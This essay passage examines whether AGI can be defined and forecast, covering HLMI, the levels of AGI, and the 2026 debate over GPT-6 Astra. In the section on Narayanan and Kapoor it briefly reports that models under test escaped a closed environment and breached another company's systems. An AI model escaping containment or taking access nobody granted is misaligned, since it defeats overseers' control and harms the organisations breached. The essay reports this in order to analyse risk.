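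A common factor could simply reflect larger training runs. Suppose that a model's score on each test is the sum of a part that depends on the size of its training run and a part specific to that test. If the variances of these parts are *T* and *U*, and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests is

*r* = *T* / (*T* + *U*)

If *T* is 4 and *U* is 1, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8, and factor analysis will yield one dominant factor. But among models with equally large training runs, the correlation is zero. We could use a model's score on one test to predict its other abilities only because the score reflects how much training it had.

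This wouldn't make the factor meaningless. If more training improves everything, including tasks nobody has tested, the size of the training run is a cause of general ability. But more training could also raise scores because it covers more of the subjects testers ask about, in which case the factor measures achievement rather than general ability. Comparing models with similar training runs would help separate the two explanations, as would checking whether the factor predicts scores on tests unlike anything in the training data.

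ARC-AGI-3 provides a rough check of that kind, with mixed results. In March 2026, models that did very well on other reasoning tests scored 0.5% or less. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, even though it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. The test setup caused part of that failure, so the score exaggerates the gap between the model's abilities. Astra later did well on both ordinary benchmarks and ARC-AGI-3's games, as one would expect if a broad improvement caused both results. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because it covers so few models.

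Even a strong common factor describes a population rather than any one member of it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people a set of mazes and found that no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation in the results, yet some individuals were very general by the team's measure. Conversely, even if scores rose together across hundreds of language models, an unusual model built for one purpose could still do very badly at everything else.

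Chollet compares *g* with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to do well at swimming and sit-ups, so a few events give a good idea of someone's fitness. This works because human bodies are built alike. A car would win a race but could not swim or do sit-ups. Current language models resemble one another more than a car resembles a runner, so a few tests may well predict how the next model will do on other familiar tests. Such predictions are much weaker for a system with a new design, or for a task unlike any that testers have tried.

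### Whether "every task" escapes the argument

A milestone such as HLMI covers every task, so developers have no list to prepare from. A machine that can't do some task hasn't met the milestone, even if no tester has thought of that task. In this respect, the milestone captures general capability better than any list could.

A set of tasks can capture general capability only if it includes tasks that don't exist yet. If companies built 10,000 separate machines, one for each task that people do today, they would achieve high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But if a new kind of work appeared the next month that none of the machines could do, HLMI would no longer exist until somebody built another machine. A general system could learn the new work by itself. The definition of HLMI could close this gap by counting "learn a new task as quickly as a person" as one of the tasks, which would bring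 it close to Chollet's idea of intelligence.

Lower thresholds are easier to meet without general capability. A system could do 90% of existing tasks because developers had prepared it for each of them, yet fail at everything new. Testing a random sample of existing tasks could confirm the 90% but would not reveal this weakness, because the sample would include no new tasks.

A standard of "every task" is broad, but no number of successes can confirm that a system meets it. Legg and Hutter accept a similar limit on their own measure and compare it to the problem of testing for randomness. Statisticians can check a sequence of digits for many kinds of pattern, but never for all. If they defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed set of checks, someone could construct an orderly sequence that passed every check. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer to define the concept in its strongest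 form and treat every test as an approximation.

That is a sensible policy for a theory, but a forecasting question needs an observable outcome. One compromise is to define the milestone by a search instead of a list. An independent group could have a year and a fixed budget to find tasks that ordinary people can learn in a day but the AI system can't. If the group found none, the milestone would count as reached. Developers couldn't prepare for particular tasks, and the question would still have an answer at the end of the year. That answer would depend on how hard and how cleverly the group searched, so the resolution criteria would have to specify the group's members, its budget and how many failures the system is allowed.

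## Whether human level is a single point: levels, gradual change and the AGI claims of 2026

Aggregate milestones and task lists both depend on the assumption that AI reaches human level on a single date. This is safe if a machine's abilities all reach that level at about the same time. If they don't, AI can meet each definition of human level on a different date, and the dates may be far apart.

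Suppose AI first matches a typical professional at ten equally important abilities, one each in 2021, 2022, 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026, 2029, 2033, 2038 and 2045.

| Definition of human level | Date |
|---|---|
| More than half of the abilities | 2026 |
| Nine of the ten | 2038 |
| All ten | 2045 |

The three definitions give dates spread over nineteen years only because AI reaches the professional level in different abilities at different times. If it reached that level in all ten abilities in 2029, all three definitions would give that date, and their wording would hardly matter.

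By some definitions, AGI has already arrived. Musser recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that it had, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas thinks that once a machine has mastered language, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of other things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, holds that today's machines don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point" for a machine to reach.

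### The case that AGI is not a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, May 2025) that no capability threshold has special significance, so an announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which they say was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether a bomb had exploded and it affected the war almost at once. They expect AGI to have neither property.

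Narayanan and Kapoor find a flaw in each of three kinds of definition. Definitions based on impact, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, describe the state of the world rather than a property of the AI system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor think people shouldn't and won't, so AI can't do that job however capable it becomes. Definitions based on a system's internals, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, are hard to apply because nobody can observe those internals well. Definitions based on test results encourage developers to build systems that do well on the tests without being useful.

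To show how little a definition may reveal, they imagine a much better version of o3, then a new OpenAI model. It can find any web page it needs and run any code it downloads, including a chess engine that makes it superhuman at chess. It plausibly meets some definitions of AGI, but it can't learn a skill from experience unless its developers retrain it, and it probably fails badly at many real jobs.

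Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity and computing did, because companies have to develop products, train workers and reorganize. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3% and was remarkable because it lasted for decades.

However, a milestone can have a date even if its effects are slow. Bell Labs built the first working transistor in December 1947, though most homes still had no computer forty years later. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly AI will spread, people shouldn't expect much to change on the day AGI arrives, but there could still be such a day. The claim that nobody could observe the threshold is a bigger problem for forecasters than slow effects are.

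Their claim that an AGI announcement would have no implications for business was also too strong when they made it. In May 2025, Microsoft would still have lost some of its rights under its agreement with OpenAI if OpenAI had reached AGI. But the companies had created that consequence by writing it into their contract, and they have since removed it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AGI would mark the point at which people lose control of AI. They distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. Power depends on the access people allow, so a more capable system isn't necessarily more powerful. An incident in 2026 weakens this distinction. According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped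 from a closed test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A capable enough system can evidently gain access that nobody meant to give it. This doesn't mean that the risk begins at one particular level, let alone at AGI.

The two also admit that AI could speed up its own development without limit, which might cause some abrupt changes. They want early warning of this, but point out that definitions of AGI don't capture it. AI might reach AGI long before or long after it could improve itself in this way.

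### A destination that is clear from far away

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answers complaints that AGI is too vague to forecast by comparing it to a destination with a vague border. Drivers who are far away can tell clearly enough where it is, but they disagree more about exactly where it begins as they get closer.

Simple arithmetic supports him. If a city's outskirts are 40 miles deep, the question of where the city starts affects only a tenth of a 400-mile trip to its far edge, but all of a 40-mile trip. Donald Michie's 1972 poll offered computer scientists answers that included 20, 50 and more than 50 years. A nineteen-year spread between definitions would have been smaller than the gap between the 20-year and 50-year answers. The same spread makes a forecast from 2026 nearly useless unless the forecaster chooses a definition.

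Others have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same disputes. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) argues that the controversy would have ended if AI had crossed the threshold, so the size of the disagreement shows that it hasn't. Narayanan and Kapoor ask why AGI's arrival wouldn't be obvious if AGI is so momentous. Irving's comparison is an answer to both, since we should expect disagreement near a vague border.

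If Irving's picture is accurate, the disputes should fade once AI is well past the border, just as nobody in the center of a city wonders whether they have reached it. But the disputes may continue if, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, people judge AGI by thinking of different fields, since AI may become useful in those fields at very different times.

The comparison also assumes that all the definitions describe roughly the same capabilities, but some may require different ones. A system that does most paid work but learns new skills inefficiently would meet OpenAI's definition without coming close to Chollet's, and further progress of the same kind might never be enough to meet Chollet's.

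### Levels of performance and breadth

If there is no single border, one could mark several. In Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind team proposed a scale that rates performance and generality separately. The levels above "No AI" are:

| Level | Standard of performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
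| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

At each level, a system can be narrow or general. Deep Blue was exceptional but narrow. In 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were already competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but the team rated them only "Emerging AGI" because they were not yet competent at most tasks.

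A general system must be able to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and asking for help when needed, whether or not anyone uses it for them. A separate scale measures how much independence people give the system, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone.

The scale helps explain why people who disagree about AGI may all be right. Morris and colleagues match Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition to Emerging AGI, Shane Legg's to Competent AGI, and the one in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional AGI. The claim that AGI has arrived could therefore be true by the first definition years before it is true by the third.

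But the team did not provide a list of tasks or say what share of them a system must do. Let *B*(*q*) be the share of cognitive tasks on which a system does at least as well as someone at percentile *q* of skilled adults. A system then reaches a level if

*B*(*q*) ≥ *b*

The team fixed *q* for each level and left *b* open. It defined the levels by performance on "most" tasks, but when discussing tests it guessed that *b* would be a very high percentage, though probably not 100%. To see how much this matters, take an invented system with these results:

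| Standard | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| 50th percentile or better | 96% |
| 90th percentile or better | 80% |
| 99th percentile or better | 55% |

This system is an Exceptional AGI if *b* is just over 50%, an Expert AGI if *b* is 75%, a Competent AGI if *b* is 95%, and at most an Emerging AGI if *b* is 98%. Because the level depends on *b*, a forecaster who names only a level has not specified which event they are forecasting.

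Morris and colleagues left this open because nobody can list everything a general system could do, so they want a test to which people keep adding tasks. Testers can easily show that a system falls short by finding things that people can typically do and it can't. Once a system passes nearly everything, including the newly added tasks, the team would assume that any remaining failures are too unusual to matter in practice. This is close to defining the milestone by a search for failures, and a forecasting question based on it would likewise need rules for the search.

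#### From levels to a profile of abilities

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, gives a system a percentile for each of ten mental faculties. The resulting profile shows when a system's abilities are uneven, which a single level would hide. Forecasters can also define many more milestones, because they can choose any percentile and any number of the ten faculties.

The framework also changes the human baseline. The 2023 levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, but the 2026 profile uses a broad sample of adults, most of whom lack any given specialist skill. The two baselines can give very different results on specialized work. Suppose 10 adults in a sample of 1,000 can read medical scans, and a system reads them better than two of those 10 and all 990 of the others. The system beats 99.2% of the whole sample but is only at the 20th percentile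 of skilled adults, which is below the Competent level. The difference should be much smaller for a faculty such as memory, which everyone uses.

Levels and profiles therefore increase the number of dates to forecast. I think this is progress only if each date has its own test, because then two people who disagree can find out which of them is wrong. Without a set of tasks and a pass mark, people will argue over whether a system is Competent or Expert instead of whether it is AGI.

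### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

These distinctions apply to OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Fried. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

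Brockman was more specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release. He thought either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. This is a forecast about opinion, which a poll could check. It also fits the idea of a wide border better than that of a single crossing.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote more bluntly on September 6, "AGI has arrived." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns.

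It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI was already here (Fortune, 2026), and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep its value. AGI can't have arrived in both March and September under one definition. Meeting the March definition is also poor evidence that AI can run an ordinary business. Huxiu describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

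Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, according to Fortune (2026). Huang did have one. That is a good reason to give his word less weight, but it isn't evidence about what Astra can do.

### What Astra passed, failed and never took

Neither Brockman nor Huang named a test, so AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests researchers had proposed. The table combines part of that comparison with the milestones from earlier surveys and bets.

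| Measure | Kind | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | Passed, with fewer actions than the median person on most levels |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Benchmark | 97.6%, with no score that marks human level |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Benchmark of computer use | 72.6%, also with no such mark |
| Turing's imitation game; the Lovelace Test of originality | Single tests | Evidence only from earlier GPT models |
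| AI Impacts' HLMI | Aggregate, every task | Not met |
| LEAP's AGI | Aggregate, every desk occupation | Never tested in full, almost certainly not met |
| OpenAI's charter | Aggregate, most valuable work | Never tested |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | List | Undecided |

Astra's clearest successes are on tests with definite goals. No complete test exists for the aggregate milestones, although a tester can show that a system misses one by finding exceptions. Physical work alone is enough to show that Astra falls short of HLMI. For LEAP's definition, the best evidence comes from a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which didn't meet the employee standard on any of the tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work. These were a few hand-picked tasks from one employer, but the failures make it very unlikely that the earlier model could do 90% of the work in every desk occupation.

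AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems, such as the stronger internal model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. That solution is evidence about what OpenAI's systems can do together, which would matter for a milestone such as HLMI that allows many machines, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Astra alone is AGI.

ARC Prize called Astra's results a step change, and Marcus agreed that the advance looked real. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he singled out Astra's ability to build symbolic models of unfamiliar games and said the key question was how robust that ability is. He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

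Toby Walsh told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he was confident there were trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right about the trivial things, since even the best models in *Humanity's First Exam*, including GPT-6.2 Astra, missed some questions that most people find easy. But such failures count against AGI only if AGI requires every ability. A system can have quite a few of them and still meet a threshold of "most" or even 90%.

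Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions themselves. What counts as economically valuable work depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, and "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans or at which tasks. She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. Her premise is sound, but the lack of a stable definition is a better reason to withhold judgment than to conclude that Astra is not AGI.

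The research firm Forrester did publish a definition of AGI beforehand, in August 2025. Its paper *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* argues that Astra meets the first of Forrester's four stages of AGI, and accuses skeptics of moving the standard toward superintelligence. Forrester was right to write down its criteria in advance, but they are weak. It defines AGI as software that pursues goals "across domains", yet a first-stage system only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision. By Forrester's own account, Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends, and its ability to collaborate is limited.

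### The argument that existing models already qualify

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego had reached a similar conclusion before Astra existed. They argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that current language models were already AGI by reasonable standards. Erika Johnson explains their reasoning in the university's own account.

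They define general intelligence as breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real competence in each. They don't require perfection, since people make mistakes even in their own specialties, or the ability to do every task, since no person can. Nor do they require a system to work the way a human mind does or to exceed human ability.

The four then ask what evidence would convince us that a person had this kind of intelligence, and sort that evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real people. The second tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that leading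 models have met the first two tiers, and that demanding the third would disqualify nearly all humans.

They answer several objections by comparing models with people. To the objection that models invent facts, they reply that people have false memories. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody doubted his intelligence. On the objection that models only recombine their training data, Bergen grants that researchers can't explain in detail how the models' abilities emerged, but the four don't accept that this makes the abilities less real.

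This is a strong argument against requiring a machine to do everything. But it compares the machine with one individual, whereas HLMI and OpenAI's charter compare it with the whole workforce, so the four could be right even if both of those milestones are decades away.

The weaker step is treating the same evidence as equally good for people and machines. Olympiad medals, like chess skill in Chollet's example, are better evidence of general ability in a person than in a machine. The comparisons with people are also used to excuse one limitation at a time. Hawking couldn't move, but he could remember last week's conversation and learn from it. Few people have all the limitations of a system that lacks a body, invents facts and forgets each session.

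The philosopher Edward Feser instead objects to the definition, arguing that the four scholars use an inadequate idea of intelligence. *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, a post on William Briggs's blog, endorses his objection and calls their idea loose and hazy. Further test results could not settle this dispute, because Feser and the four scholars could agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

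### Facts about Astra and choices of definition

Many of these disagreements would remain even if we had a complete record of how Astra would perform on any task anyone could give it, in any setup.

| Dispute | Would the record settle it? |
|---|---|
| Whether Astra's skill at modeling new games carries over to open-ended work | Yes |
| Whether there are easy things that children can do and Astra can't | Yes |
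| Whether a few such failures rule out AGI | No |
| Whether learning has to last beyond one session | No |
| Whether a system that needed vast training data can count | No |
| Whether physical work matters | No |

Marcus's question about robustness is factual, and probably the most important one for an employer. Bach's demand for learning from less data is a choice of definition, since nobody disputes that current models trained on enormous amounts of text. Walsh makes a factual prediction about what Astra can't do and also adopts a definition under which that inability matters.

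Goertzel's opinion of Astra shows how easily the two get mixed up. He told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. If Astra could do all of Goertzel's work faster than he can, an economist might call it human-level on that evidence alone. Goertzel doesn't, because he means something else by the term.

How quickly AGI would change the economy is also a factual question. The answer depends on what companies, workers and governments do, so no record of Astra's abilities could provide it.

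### Forecasting narrower events and measured effects

Forecasters could avoid having to define AGI by asking about several narrower events instead. They might give separate dates for a robot that can wire a house, an AI system that can run a research project for a month, and one that can do a bookkeeper's job without supervision. People with different ideas of AGI could then agree on whether each one had happened.

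Forecasters should predict reliability separately from accuracy. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that a paper coauthored by Narayanan and Kapoor proposes measuring the two separately because reliability has lagged behind. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%. A single date for "human-level" software work would hide that tenfold difference.

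Another option is to forecast effects, such as employment, wages or economic growth. Many people want to know about these, and statistical agencies already measure them. Measuring them doesn't require deciding whether Astra is AGI. The effects can be mixed, as Huxiu's examples show. In a survey by the European Central Bank, companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff, while employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than expected.

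Both options have drawbacks. A set of narrow events is another task list, with the usual gaps, and its separate dates don't give a date for general capability. The events can also become obsolete, as the Loebner Prize did, which makes it hard to compare forecasts across decades.

Measured effects depend on more than AI. A recession can reduce hiring of young people, and a law can keep a capable system out of hospitals for years. Effects also come late. A government that watched only employment would learn that machines could do most office work only after employers had begun to replace people with them, though it might have wanted several years' notice.
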